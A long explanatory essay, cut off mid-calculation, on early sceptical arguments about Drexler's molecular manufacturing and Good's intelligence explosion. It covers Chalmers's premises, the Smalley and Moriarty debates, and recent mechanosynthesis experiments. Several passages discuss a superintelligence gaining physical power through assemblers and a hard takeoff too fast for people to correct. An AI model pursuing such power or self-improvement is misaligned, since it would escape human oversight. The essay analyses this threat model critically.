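# Early sceptical arguments about molecular manufacturing and the intelligence explosion

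## The two predictions and the people who argued about them

Molecular manufacturing is a proposed way of making large objects with machines that guide reactive molecules into place. An intelligence explosion is a predicted process in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones still. The first idea comes from the work of the American engineer K. Eric Drexler in the 1980s, and the second from a 1960s paper by the British statistician I. J. Good. By about 2008 the same people were often defending both. Many of them were transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, and some feared that a sufficiently intelligent machine would wipe humanity out. Over the next six years or so, physicists, economists, programmers, novelists and several members of their own circle argued that they were wrong.

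### Drexler's two designs

Drexler described molecular manufacturing in two books, and the machines in them differ so much that an objection to the first design may not apply to the second. *Engines of Creation* (1986), written for the general public, centres on the assembler, a hypothetical molecular machine that builds other structures, possibly including copies of itself. Freitas and Merkle (2004) reproduce his specification in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. Conveyors bring molecules to a stubby robot arm about a hundred atoms long. The arm, controlled by a mechanically read tape, moves each molecule into place on an unfinished object, where it bonds on contact. This is mechanosynthesis, the making or breaking of chemical bonds by mechanically positioning the reacting molecules.

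Drexler also estimated how fast such a machine could copy itself. He put the arms, tape reader, chemical processors and a simple computer at less than 150 million atoms in all, then assumed a billion to be safe. Placing a million atoms a second, the machine would copy itself in a thousand seconds, about the time a bacterium takes. Each copy would then do the same, so the population would double every thousand seconds. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, one assembler in a bottle of chemicals would become 2^36, or more than 68 billion, and Drexler calculated that the population would weigh a ton in less than a day. This rapid growth led to the worry about "grey goo", tiny replicators that outcompete living things and use up the planet's resources. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that interviewed Drexler and four other specialists about the risks, reports his view that this could not happen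 by accident and that someone would have to design it deliberately.

Drexler wrote in *Engines of Creation* that assemblers would let people build almost anything the laws of nature allow, and he used the phrase "universal assembler" in a section heading. Some critics took him to be promising a machine that could make anything. But Freitas and Merkle point out that the phrase appears nowhere else in the book, and that Drexler also says there that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist".

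In the main design of his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler replaced the free-floating, self-copying assembler with what people later called a nanofactory, an enclosed factory of fixed molecular machines. Each machine does a specialised job and cannot reproduce, though a complete factory might make all the parts for another one. *Looking Forward*, a chapter from a popular book of the same period that the Foresight Institute keeps online, calls such a factory "rigid, preprogrammed and specialized" and contrasts it with a living cell.

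In the 1992 design, as Freitas and Merkle summarise it, small organic molecules enter in solution. A mechanism sorts and orients them, and mill-like machines join them into blocks about a micrometre (a millionth of a metre) across. Larger, slower manipulator arms then assemble the blocks. After ten stages and about an hour, the factory delivers a one-kilogram object some 20 centimetres wide. Drexler called the scheme convergent assembly. To show why it needs so few stages, he imagined a car made of a thousand parts, each made of a thousand smaller parts, and so on. Each level up multiplies length by ten, so ten levels are enough to get from molecules to a car.

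These designs mainly use diamondoid, a stiff, covalently bonded material resembling diamond. Stiffness matters because heat makes everything vibrate at this scale, and a floppy arm would bond atoms in the wrong place. Drexler thought thick, stiff arms could keep errors to one in a trillion. Physicists such as Richard Jones, then at the University of Sheffield, instead expected progress to come from soft nanotechnology, machinery that works as biology does, with flexible molecules, self-assembly and random thermal motion.

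Drexler had built none of these machines. He used what he called exploratory engineering, which means calculating from known physical law what future machines could do before anyone can build them. He told Open Philanthropy that the evidence for the factory was stronger than the evidence for the mobile assemblers. Britain's Royal Society dismissed molecular manufacturing in a few pages of a report on nanotechnology. Those pages seem to address the design in *Engines*, and Open Philanthropy could not tell how far the criticism applied to the later design.

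### From human-level AI to superintelligence

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which would leave people far behind. Good added that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He was in favour of building one, and opened the paper, which most writers date to 1965, by claiming that human survival depends on doing so early. He expected one by 2000.

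Good needed only a few sentences for the argument. The philosopher David Chalmers later took it apart, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which step fails. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three grades of machine. Human-level AI, which he writes simply as "AI", is at least as intelligent as an average person. (Other writers drew the line elsewhere, often at a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks.) AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He then argues:

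1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++. Each premise is qualified by "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create more intelligent systems. Examples are a nuclear war and a decision to ban the research.

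Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to emulate. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it faster. The second premise rests on what he calls an extendible method, one that is easy to improve once it works. Computer programs and learning algorithms are usually extendible, but biological reproduction is not, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation may not be extendible either, because past a certain point a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent.

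The third premise is Good's step, and Chalmers thinks it is the most promising one to attack. It assumes a proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis could fail if intelligence has an upper limit, if more intelligent systems are not better designers, or if returns diminish. In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, a 10 percent gain leads to a 5 percent gain in the next generation and 2.5 percent in the one after. If the gains kept halving, intelligence would level off about 21 percent above its starting point.

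Some readers will doubt that intelligence is one measurable thing. Chalmers answers that the argument needs only a narrower ability, such as programming. If people can make systems that program better than they do, and those systems can make even better ones in turn, then programming ability explodes, along with any other ability that rises with it.

His conclusion is also much less dramatic than many people on either side assumed. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. The three premises do not establish a hard takeoff, or "foom", which is an intelligence explosion that takes only hours to months, too fast for people to respond. Arguments for a hard takeoff usually add a claim about speed. The best-known early version was written in 1996 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, later the leading researcher at the Singularity Institute. He supposed that computing speed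 doubles with every two years of designers' work. Once the designers are themselves programs running on those computers, each doubling takes half as long as the one before: two years, then one year, then six months. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into four years, though physical limits would end the process well before infinity. Yudkowsky expected a singularity by 2021 and afterwards disowned the estimate. That date has passed without one, as has Good's.

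"Singularity" was the popular name for these ideas, and it caused confusion because people meant different things by it. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and best-selling author, mostly meant accelerating technological change. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer who introduced the term, meant a point beyond which nobody can predict events. Chalmers uses it for Good's intelligence explosion.

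### How the two predictions became joined

Neither prediction depends on the other. Good's argument involves no molecular machinery, and a nanofactory that follows stored instructions need not be intelligent. On his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, John Danaher distinguished intelligence from power, meaning the capacity to act in the real world, and noted in *The Singularity* (2012) that a machine might have great intelligence and no power. Molecular manufacturing could give it that power. Given chemicals and energy, a superintelligence with one working assembler could, by Drexler's arithmetic, have a ton of machinery within a day without hiring anyone or buying a factory.

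The Singularity Institute, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013, was the most prominent organisation warning of the danger of an intelligence explosion. Its *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* explains the idea through Good's passage, and its writers often used nanotechnology to show how an AI might act in the physical world. Drexler, in turn, expected AI systems to do much of the engineering for molecular machines. One application he proposed in *Nanosystems* was computers that perform 10^16 instructions per second per watt. An AI running on such computers could think faster and design better hardware.

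Kurzweil joined the two in another way. He forecast that machine intelligence would match human intelligence within a quarter of a century, that nanorobots would work inside human bodies and brains, and that people and machines would merge on the way to a singularity in 2045. This was the version most outsiders knew. In the comments under *Coming soon (or not)*, a 2008 post on his blog Soft Machines, Jones argued that it was a legitimate target because Drexler's kind of nanotechnology was central to it. He also granted that one could construct a singularity without that nanotechnology. He was right on both points, and the second limits what his criticism could achieve. If molecular manufacturing fails, a superintelligence loses its fastest proposed route to physical power, but Good's argument still depends on its own premises.

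### Where the argument took place

Most of the argument took place outside universities, and Chalmers suspects that the subject's speculative flavour put academics off. Transhumanists had been discussing nanotechnology and machine intelligence on the Extropian mailing lists since the early 1990s. Drexler co-founded the Foresight Institute, which promoted molecular manufacturing, and was still its chairman when he wrote *Machine-Phase Nanotechnology* (2001) for Scientific American. He later left. In 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated how suddenly AI would advance on the blog Overcoming Bias. The next year Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality where the Singularity Institute's supporters argued with some of its most persistent critics. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank with transhumanist roots, published writers from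 both camps.

The argument reached a wider public mainly through the June 2008 issue of IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of a professional body for electrical engineers. Its special report on the singularity had articles on economics, consciousness, robotics and nanotechnology, and Jones wrote the one on nanotechnology. The press release advertised the idea "in all its loopy glory", which transhumanists disliked.

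| Participant | Part in the argument |
|---|---|
| K. Eric Drexler | Engineer who proposed molecular manufacturing |
| Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle | Researchers who developed designs for diamondoid machines and nanofactories |
| Chris Phoenix | Research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology; thought nanofactories could come quickly with enough money |
| Richard Smalley | Nobel laureate in chemistry who disputed Drexler's assemblers in print |
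| Richard Jones | Physicist who argued for soft nanotechnology over rigid machines |
| Philip Moriarty | Nottingham physicist who thought molecular manufacturing feasible only with a limited range of materials |
| Ray Kurzweil | Inventor who forecast a singularity in 2045 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Singularity Institute researcher who warned of a hard takeoff |
| Robin Hanson | Economist who doubted that one AI would suddenly pull ahead |
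| Nick Bostrom | Oxford philosopher who studied the risks of superintelligence |
| Michael Anissimov | Transhumanist blogger who thought molecular manufacturing likely in the end |
| Ben Goertzel | AI researcher who wanted to build human-level AI and thought the Singularity Institute too fearful |
| Charles Stross | Novelist who wrote fiction about the singularity and then argued against it |
| Dale Carrico | Critic who treated transhumanism as a pseudo-religion |

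Academic philosophers joined the debate after Chalmers's paper, which drew 26 commentaries. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers counted about four authors who thought a singularity likely, eleven who leaned that way or discussed it sympathetically, three who were mildly sceptical and seven who were wholly sceptical. He complained that only three of those seven had engaged with his arguments in any detail.

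### Four sceptical claims

A sceptic could mean that a prediction is physically impossible, or that it is possible but impractical, or remote, or not sudden. People on both sides confused these claims. For example, the contents page of the Spectrum issue included the claim that tiny robots able to repair the body "violate the laws of physics". The Foresight Institute objected that Jones's article made no such claim, and quoted his book *Soft Machines*, in which he says he does not think Drexler's approach "fundamentally contradicts any physical laws". Impossibility is the strongest of the four claims, since a single working example would refute it. For AI, it means that the brain does something no artificial system could ever reproduce.

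Jones argued that rigid nanomachines might work in too few environments to be of much use. If they needed a vacuum and very low temperatures, he wrote, their economic importance would be "virtually nil". Anissimov disagreed about the costs, a question that no law of physics settles. He thought machines that could make solar cells and chemical plants with almost no human labour would pay for themselves even if they had to be cooled with liquid helium. Jones answered that some industrial processes do require high vacuum or liquid helium, but that they are very expensive.

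A claim that a technology is remote is a claim about when it will arrive, and someone can doubt the date while accepting nearly everything else. Open Philanthropy found that Drexler and Phoenix thought a consequential form of molecular manufacturing was possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed, while Jones, Moriarty and the bioengineer Adam Marblestone thought it would take longer. Chalmers defended the intelligence explosion, but wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he gave it a better than even chance by 2100. Danaher even said that the subject deserves thought whether the technology is a decade or a thousand years away. That may be right, but the date greatly affects how many people should drop other work for it.

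The last kind of sceptic expects the technology to arrive but denies that it will change everything at once. Danaher set out a scale of positions running from no AI, through human-level AI and AI+, to a full explosion, and a person can consistently accept AI+ and reject the explosion. Hanson complained that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be interesting, because rising IQ scores and cultural development would lead to vastly greater intelligence anyway. Chalmers replied that IQ scores, at three points a decade, would rise by only 90 points in three hundred years, far short of the gap between a mouse and a human. A commenter on Soft Machines made a similar case for gradual change from molecular manufacturing, estimating that the capital cost of manufacturing was about 5 percent of American output, so even if nanofactories eliminated it, the economy would get a single boost comparable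 to the one from the internet. Another replied that cheap, abundant solar power alone would be worth more than that. For anyone worried about AI, the argument for gradual change mattered most, because a slow transition would give people time to notice a dangerous system and correct it.

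## Can a machine build objects by placing molecules one at a time?

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes (hollow cages of carbon atoms), argued that a machine could not build objects this way. He came closer than most critics to calling molecular manufacturing impossible. He made his case in Scientific American in September 2001, and Drexler replied with an open letter. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced four letters between the two men in Chemical & Engineering News in December 2003. Drexler's first letter quoted Smalley's own saying that when scientists call something impossible, "they're probably wrong".

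### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

When an atom forms a new bond in a chemical reaction, several atoms around it shift as well. Smalley reasoned that a machine controlling the reaction would have to control all of them, which would take many tiny fingers. The fingers would also be made of atoms, so that many would not fit in a space about a nanometre (a billionth of a metre) across. This was the "fat fingers" problem. The "sticky fingers" problem was that a finger bonded to an atom firmly enough to carry it might not release it in the right place.

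Drexler replied that none of his designs had such fingers. He had always proposed to position reactive molecules, whose atoms don't need to be held because they stay bonded to their neighbours while the molecule reacts. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in living cells, and ribosomes, the structures that assemble proteins, both work without fingers. Smalley tried to extend his argument to molecules, writing that a bigger building block has more atoms to control and so needs even more fingers.

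Drexler had the stronger argument. A chemist can make complicated molecules in a flask without controlling individual atoms, because most possible rearrangements require too much energy to happen. This answers the "fat fingers" objection but only partly answers the "sticky fingers" one. A tool will release its load if the load bonds more strongly to the object than to the tool, but someone has to find such a tool for every new reaction.

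### Enzymes and water

Smalley then changed his argument. He asked where the enzymes would come from if assemblers worked like enzymes, and how the machine would detect when one needed replacing. He also claimed that enzymes work only in water, so an assembler that relied on them could never make silicon crystals, steel, or most of the other materials that modern technology needs. If Drexler had in mind something that was as selective as an enzyme but worked without water, Smalley said, it would belong to "a vast area of chemistry that has eluded us for centuries".

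Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together, whereas chemists rely on solvent and random motion. Holding the molecules in position would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping stray molecules from meeting. Fixed chemical groups beside the reaction site could do some of what water does for an enzyme. With well-chosen ingredients, he wrote, each device could carry out millions of reactions a second as reliably as a computer switches bits.

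Smalley's weakest claim was the one about water. Chemists had been running some enzymes in nearly dry organic solvents since the 1980s, and manufacturers already grew diamond films from hot gas. He made a better argument in his last letter, where he granted that pushing two molecules together would produce a reaction but said it would usually be the wrong one. Drexler advised changing the conditions or choosing another product in such cases. Smalley replied that he had never seen a convincing reason to think that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work this way.

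Drexler does not answer that question in his letters, and perhaps nobody could in a letter, because the length of the list depends on the particular reactions, and someone has to try them.

### Moriarty's objection

Philip Moriarty, a Nottingham physicist whose research involved moving atoms and molecules, exchanged long letters with Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology in 2004 and 2005. Moriarty saw no obvious errors in the physics of *Nanosystems*, but he objected that nobody had checked the individual chemical steps against the way real surfaces behave. He raised three specific difficulties.

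One difficulty is that surfaces rearrange themselves. Cutting a crystal removes some neighbours of the atoms at the new surface, leaving those atoms with unused bonds, called dangling bonds. On silicon, surface atoms pair up to use some of these bonds, which moves them out of their original positions. A machine following a fixed plan would then be working on a surface that no longer matched the plan. A molecule may also react at the site next to the intended one. And experimenters usually do not know which atoms are at the very end of the tip they are using, so the same movement can give different results on different days.

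In the comments under Jones's post *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, Moriarty explained why Drexler was wise to concentrate on diamond. A diamond surface capped with hydrogen keeps the arrangement of the crystal beneath it and has no dangling bonds, which makes it one of the few surfaces suitable for changing site by site. The same method is therefore unlikely to work on most other materials.

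Phoenix thought the choice of chemistry hardly mattered for many applications. He argued that covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons, are "digital" because two atoms are either bonded or not, so engineers should be able to design with molecules without dealing with the chemical details. Moriarty replied that the reactions are the "machine language" that everything else depends on, and that he expected every proposed system to have problems like those he had raised. He added that no one had demonstrated any of the reactions described in *Nanosystems* in the 15 years since physicists first positioned single atoms, and that he knew of no group trying.

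### One diamond reaction, step by step

A drawing that Drexler supplied for the 2003 letters shows a reaction for adding one carbon atom to an object. Baum gives it a one-sentence caption. At greater length, it goes like this:

1. The tool ends in two carbon atoms joined by a double bond. Carbon normally forms four bonds, but the outermost atom has only this double one, so it is extremely reactive. Chemists call the group a vinylidenecarbene.
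2. The machine lowers the tool onto a strained alkene, a pair of double-bonded carbon atoms that the surrounding structure bends out of their preferred shape. The outermost carbon bonds to the pair. Drexler's path has no energy barrier, so the reaction needs no heat to start it.
3. The tool turns through 90 degrees. A double bond consists of a sigma bond, which runs straight between the two atoms, and a weaker pi bond, which holds only while the atoms keep the same orientation. The twist breaks the pi bond.
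4. The tool pulls away and breaks the sigma bond. The carbon atom stays behind on the object.

This could fail in many ways. The tool may react with a stray gas molecule before it arrives, which would make it useless, and the machine would need a way to detect this. The alkene has to be bare, so hydrogen must first be stripped from that part of the surface, and the exposed atoms may then rearrange. Carbenes also react readily with carbon–hydrogen bonds, which cover the rest of a hydrogen-capped surface, so a sideways error of a fraction of a nanometre could put the carbon in the wrong place.

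The twist and the pull strain every bond between the machine's arm and the object, and the weakest one will break, which may not be the intended one. Even if the step succeeds, the new atom has only two of its four bonds, and the machine has to carry out the next step before the atom reacts with something else. Nobody has reported carrying out this reaction, so these are guesses about where it would go wrong, but Moriarty wanted someone to check this kind of problem.

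Freitas and Merkle worked on a variant that places carbon atoms two at a time. In their best-known tool, a pair of carbon atoms hangs from two germanium atoms. Carbon bonds less strongly to germanium than to carbon, so the pair should stay on the diamond when the tool withdraws. This directly addresses the sticky fingers problem. Moriarty called their quantum-chemical calculations "nice" but said they had no coherent strategy for carrying out the steps. The evidence for the tool came from simulations, which are hard to get right for reactions of this kind.

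### Experiments up to Moriarty's own

The instrument for testing this is the scanning probe microscope. The most common type, the scanning tunnelling microscope (STM), holds a sharp needle less than a nanometre above a surface while a small current flows across the gap. The current depends very strongly on the distance, so it shows where the atoms are, and the needle can also move them. In 1990 Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM slid 35 xenon atoms across nickel to spell "IBM", at about 4 degrees above absolute zero (4 kelvin, or K). But xenon hardly bonds to anything, so they were positioning atoms rather than joining them chemically.

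Silicon was a harder test because its atoms are bonded covalently. In the 1990s experimenters learned to knock single hydrogen atoms off a silicon surface with electrons from the needle, but this method breaks bonds with current and does not position atoms mechanically. In 2003 Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues at Osaka University came closer to what Drexler had in mind. Working at 78 K with no voltage, they pressed a tip into silicon, pulled out a chosen atom, and also managed to put an atom back into a hole. In 2008 Yoshiaki Sugimoto and colleagues wrote the letters "Si" at room temperature by swapping silicon atoms on a tip for tin atoms in a surface.

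Moriarty was still correct that nobody had demonstrated a step from *Nanosystems*, since Drexler's steps used carbon tools. But machines were already making and breaking covalent bonds by force alone. They could not build upwards. Oyabu and Sugimoto exchanged atoms within a single layer of an existing surface, but a three-dimensional part needs a second layer on top.

In 2008 Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council gave Moriarty £1.67 million over five years to attempt mechanosynthesis, including reactions that Freitas and Merkle had proposed for diamond. Moriarty was a leading critic, and the advocates helped him plan the test, which is to both sides' credit. The best-known result came in 2011, on silicon at about 5 K, when his group used the force from a tip to flip pairs of surface atoms between their two tilts. This showed fine mechanical control of a bond, but the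 group did not move any atom to a new site or add anything to the surface. A 2012 paper from the group, subtitled "Probing the probe", examined how the state of the tip affected the results, one of the difficulties Moriarty had raised with Phoenix.

### Turning the microscope upside down

Freitas and Merkle had meanwhile gone into business. Damian Allis, a chemist who joined the Nanofactory Corporation in 2008, recounts its history in a biographical note on his blog, under *Frontiers of Longevity Science*. The Canadian Bank Note Company bought the firm in 2017, and it is now CBN Nano Technologies of Ottawa. For years it published almost nothing. In a 2025 post announcing its first experimental paper, *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), Allis explained that the company had been filing patent applications instead of publishing journal articles. So the lack of papers in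 the 2010s did not mean that everyone had given up. The patents do not show that anything worked, though, because an inventor can patent a method without demonstrating it in a laboratory.

The firm's main idea addresses the problem of the unknown tip. Experimenters often prepare an STM needle by touching it to the surface, which leaves a more or less random cluster of atoms at the end. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, swapped the roles of needle and surface. They replaced the needle with a silicon pyramid and heated it to 1,200 °C to give it a clean, flat top tens of nanometres across, where they build. Opposite it is a silicon surface sprinkled with tall molecules, each of which serves as a tip. The experimenters know what every tip consists of because chemists made the molecules in bulk,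 and after using one they move to the next.

The body of each molecule is adamantane, a cage of ten carbon atoms arranged as in diamond, with a germanium atom replacing one of the carbons. Three legs attach it to the silicon. Two carbon atoms are at the top, under a protective iodine atom. A voltage removes the iodine and exposes a highly reactive end.

To remove a hydrogen atom from the pyramid, Barrera and colleagues lined up a molecule beneath it, turned off the voltage, and brought the two surfaces together in steps of 50 picometres, about a third of the length of a carbon–carbon bond. They calculated that the hydrogen faces an energy barrier while the surfaces are far apart, and that the barrier vanishes as the surfaces get closer. The hydrogen then moves to the carbon even though there is almost no heat. The experimenters removed the hydrogen atom they were aiming at in 27 of 28 trials.

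### Putting carbon down

Construction also requires adding atoms, and the same firm reported placing carbon in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used voltage pulses to remove two hydrogen atoms from hydrogen-capped silicon, which left two dangling bonds facing each other. They pressed a molecule's reactive end against this spot and pulled it back. The molecule's carbon–germanium bond broke, and the two carbon atoms stayed on the silicon, attached at both ends.

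They then repeated the process nine times to make an X of 18 carbon atoms. They also placed a second pair of atoms onto a first pair, which gave a chain of four, and built two such chains side by side. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, tried the same tool on bare silicon, and then a redesigned tool meant only for removing silicon atoms. The counts from these papers and the hydrogen experiment are:

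| Operation | Surface | Temperature | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one hydrogen atom | Hydrogen-capped silicon | 4.4 K | 27 of 28 |
| Place one pair of carbon atoms | Hydrogen-capped silicon | 4 K | 184 of 197 |
| Place a second pair beside the first | Hydrogen-capped silicon | 4 K | 71 of 73 |
| Extend one pair to a chain of four | Hydrogen-capped silicon | 4 K | 45 of 49 |
| Extend the neighbouring pair as well | Hydrogen-capped silicon | 4 K | 27 of 32 |
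| Place one pair of carbon atoms | Bare silicon | 4 K | 107 of 197 |
| Remove one silicon atom, redesigned tool | Bare silicon | 4 K | 63 of 63 |
| Remove one silicon atom, redesigned tool | Bare silicon | 77 K | 100 of 100 |

If these results hold up, Smalley was wrong that controlled reactions need enzymes and water. The reactions took place in a vacuum, between two dry surfaces, with a single straight movement in and out. He was partly right about unwanted reactions. On bare silicon, the tool placed carbon in only about half of the trials, and in many of the others it pulled out a silicon atom.

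The same numbers bear on the argument between Moriarty and Phoenix, and I think most readers would award this part of it to Moriarty.

The surface chemistry and the design of the tool both mattered a great deal. The same tool succeeded 93 percent of the time on capped silicon and 54 percent on bare silicon. Blue and colleagues then replaced the tool's germanium atom with carbon to strengthen the bond that had been breaking, and the tool stopped leaving carbon behind altogether. They also shortened its legs, so the improvement may not be due to the new atom alone. The last two rows of the table still partly support Phoenix, because the result does look digital once the chemistry is right. However, 100 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3 percent.

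All three of Moriarty's difficulties appeared in the experiments. Cowie and colleagues counted 351 attempts to place carbon on capped silicon, and in nine of them the tool took a hydrogen atom from a nearby site. On bare silicon, removing two atoms from neighbouring rows made the surface rearrange into a new pair, and in one case the surface seems to have rearranged while the microscope was scanning it. The inverted design deals with the unknown tip better than any earlier approach, but the experimenters still have to pick out the molecules that landed upright.

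The tool avoids the sticky fingers problem only if the carbon–germanium bond breaks before the carbon–silicon bond, leaving the carbon on the silicon. Cowie and colleagues calculated the strengths of the two bonds as 5.200 and 5.139 electronvolts respectively, which makes the germanium bond very slightly stronger. On those figures alone, the tool should have kept its carbon about half the time, but in the experiment it released the carbon nearly every time. The calculated difference is too small to determine which bond breaks first, so the evidence that the step works comes from the experiment.

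### How good the evidence is

Cowie and colleagues measured the success counts but partly inferred the identity of the products. An STM image does not identify the atoms in it, so they compared their images with simulated ones and ruled out other structures. Their account of how the atoms move during the reaction comes entirely from simulation. *Electron-Induced Formation of C2 on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene* (MacLean, Savoie and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful cross-check, although its authors work for the same firm. They made carbon pairs on bare silicon by another route, using electrons to strip the hydrogen from acetylene, and found the same kinds of structure.

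Every result in the table comes from CBN Nano Technologies, which holds patents on the technology and hopes to sell it. Freitas and Merkle are among the authors. The papers are preprints, and *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM* (Posch, 2026), a report on the website Hackaday, describes the carbon study as pre-publication. Blue and colleagues keep their underlying data private as company property, though academics may ask for it, and they mention using Microsoft Copilot to simulate referees' comments. None of this is a reason to think the results are false. The papers report failures as well as successes and describe the method in enough detail for another well-equipped laboratory to attempt it. Until one does, the results deserve less confidence than the counts alone would justify.

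Peer-reviewed work from other laboratories has taken a different direction. In 2019, Katharina Kaiser and colleagues reported in Science that they had made a ring of 18 carbon atoms by using a microscope tip to remove unwanted groups from a larger molecule. This is precise carbon chemistry on a single molecule, but Cowie and colleagues point out that most structures made this way lie flat along the surface. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory has developed an AI system that manipulates individual molecules. The system could eventually make such work faster, but whether a given bond will form is a separate question.

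### From 18 atoms to a part

A cube of diamond ten nanometres wide contains about 176,000 atoms. Building it two atoms at a time would take 88,000 placements. At the 93 percent success rate for a single pair, nine placements in a row would all succeed a little more than half the time, and a hundred would all succeed about once in a thousand tries. To have an even chance of finishing the cube without a mistake, a machine would have to average no more than about one error in 127,000 placements. The rate Drexler hoped for, one in a trillion, would be more than good enough, but the measured error rate is 7 percent.

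Correcting mistakes along the way would make this requirement much less strict. Smalley had asked how an assembler could correct its mistakes, and Blue and colleagues have a first example. When one of their operations left a loose silicon atom on the surface, they used another molecule to pick it up. Their largest pattern is an L-shaped pit made by removing about ten atoms.

The experiments are further from producing a solid part than the error rates suggest. The carbon structures are pairs and short chains lying on silicon, and the most anyone has added to a carbon pair is one more pair. No one at the firm has reported joining carbon atoms into the three-dimensional network that makes diamond stiff, or placing any atom on diamond. Each molecule also works only once. The experimenters take an image after every 50-picometre advance, then look for a fresh molecule, whereas Drexler's factory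 would have to reload its tools and use them millions of times a second.

Allis nevertheless writes in *Frontiers of Longevity Science* that the 2026 results resolved "a feasibility debate" more than three decades old. If he means the debate with Smalley over whether a machine can make chosen covalent bonds by positioning molecules in a vacuum, he has a good case, subject to replication. But by his own count the firm has shown only the removal of three elements and the addition of carbon pairs. Wang, in *Practical Molecular Nanotechnology Tools Proven to Precisely Move Hundreds of Carbon Dimers*, estimates that published papers demonstrate or strongly imply 60 to 70 percent of what an early tool system requires. Wang was one of the company's first investors, and his percentage is a poor measure of how hard the remaining requirements are to meet.

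People who want molecular manufacturing to succeed also disagree about the route. Freitas and Merkle pursued mechanosynthesis with probes from the start. Drexler's 2003 letter proposed starting with self-assembling molecules in solution and using them to build machines with gradually better control, so slow progress on the Ottawa route would not count directly against his. Jones thought neither route offered a clear path from the technology of the time to a diamond factory. Around the time of the Moriarty letters, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology called a working fabricator "within a decade" plausible, which Jones considered highly implausible even if the science had been ready. Barrera and colleagues reported removing single hydrogen atoms about eleven years after that decade ended.

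## Would rigid machines work amid heat and sticky surfaces?

The Ottawa researchers used a large instrument to bring two surfaces together in a vacuum, mostly at about 4 K. Drexler's factory would itself be made of molecular parts, and he did most of his calculations for room temperature. The medical robots that Kurzweil expected would have to work in blood. Richard Jones thought the supporters of these machines had badly underestimated how hard such conditions would be on small rigid parts.

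### Jones's case

In his book *Soft Machines*, Jones asked readers to imagine mending a bicycle a few nanometres long. In the passage quoted in Semiconductor Digest's *Nature's wiggly widgets offer nanotechnology model*, the parts constantly flex and jiggle, and they tend to stick together when they touch. Screws left in a pot have jumped out by themselves and are zigzagging towards the garage door.

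Jones (2008), in *Rupturing The Nanotech Rapture*, made the same case to the readers of IEEE Spectrum. The extracts in the Foresight Institute's *Which way(s) to advanced nanotechnology* list the main difficulties. To a nanoscale object, water is as thick as molasses, and its molecules knock the object about at random (Brownian motion). Nearby molecules also attract one another through the van der Waals force, so things stick together, especially proteins. Jones concluded that nobody knew whether complicated rigid machines, even ones made of diamond, could survive in these conditions.

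Jones never claimed that such robots would break the laws of physics, although the magazine's contents page did. The article's subtitle said only that medical nanobots would be "more bio than bot". In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, Jones wrote that diamondoid machines would be "very much more difficult to implement" than their supporters thought. He also doubted that they would be worth the trouble, because other technologies would improve during the decades it took to build them. Under his 2005 Soft Machines post *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, he told a commenter that he would reject a $50 million proposal to develop the technology but would suggest $2 million for preliminary studies.

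Freitas and Merkle replied with nine short points in *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology* (2008), calling Jones's problems "well-known research challenges, not showstoppers". They were right that the problems were known, since their Nanofactory Collaboration had been compiling a list of technical challenges since 2001 and had added Jones's to it. Jones went through the nine points in a 2009 post, on the same page as Soft Machines' *Natural complexity, engineering simplicity*. He answered that knowing about a problem doesn't solve it, and that nobody can tell what the showstoppers will be until the work has started.

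### How far heat moves a part

Some of this can be settled with a short calculation. Think of a robot arm as a spring that holds its tip over a target. Heat makes the tip wander around the target, and the spring pulls it back. Pushing the tip a distance x off target takes energy equal to half the stiffness times x². In classical physics, heat gives each such spring an average energy of half of Boltzmann's constant times the temperature. Setting the two equal gives the typical position error:

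error = √(Boltzmann's constant × temperature / stiffness)

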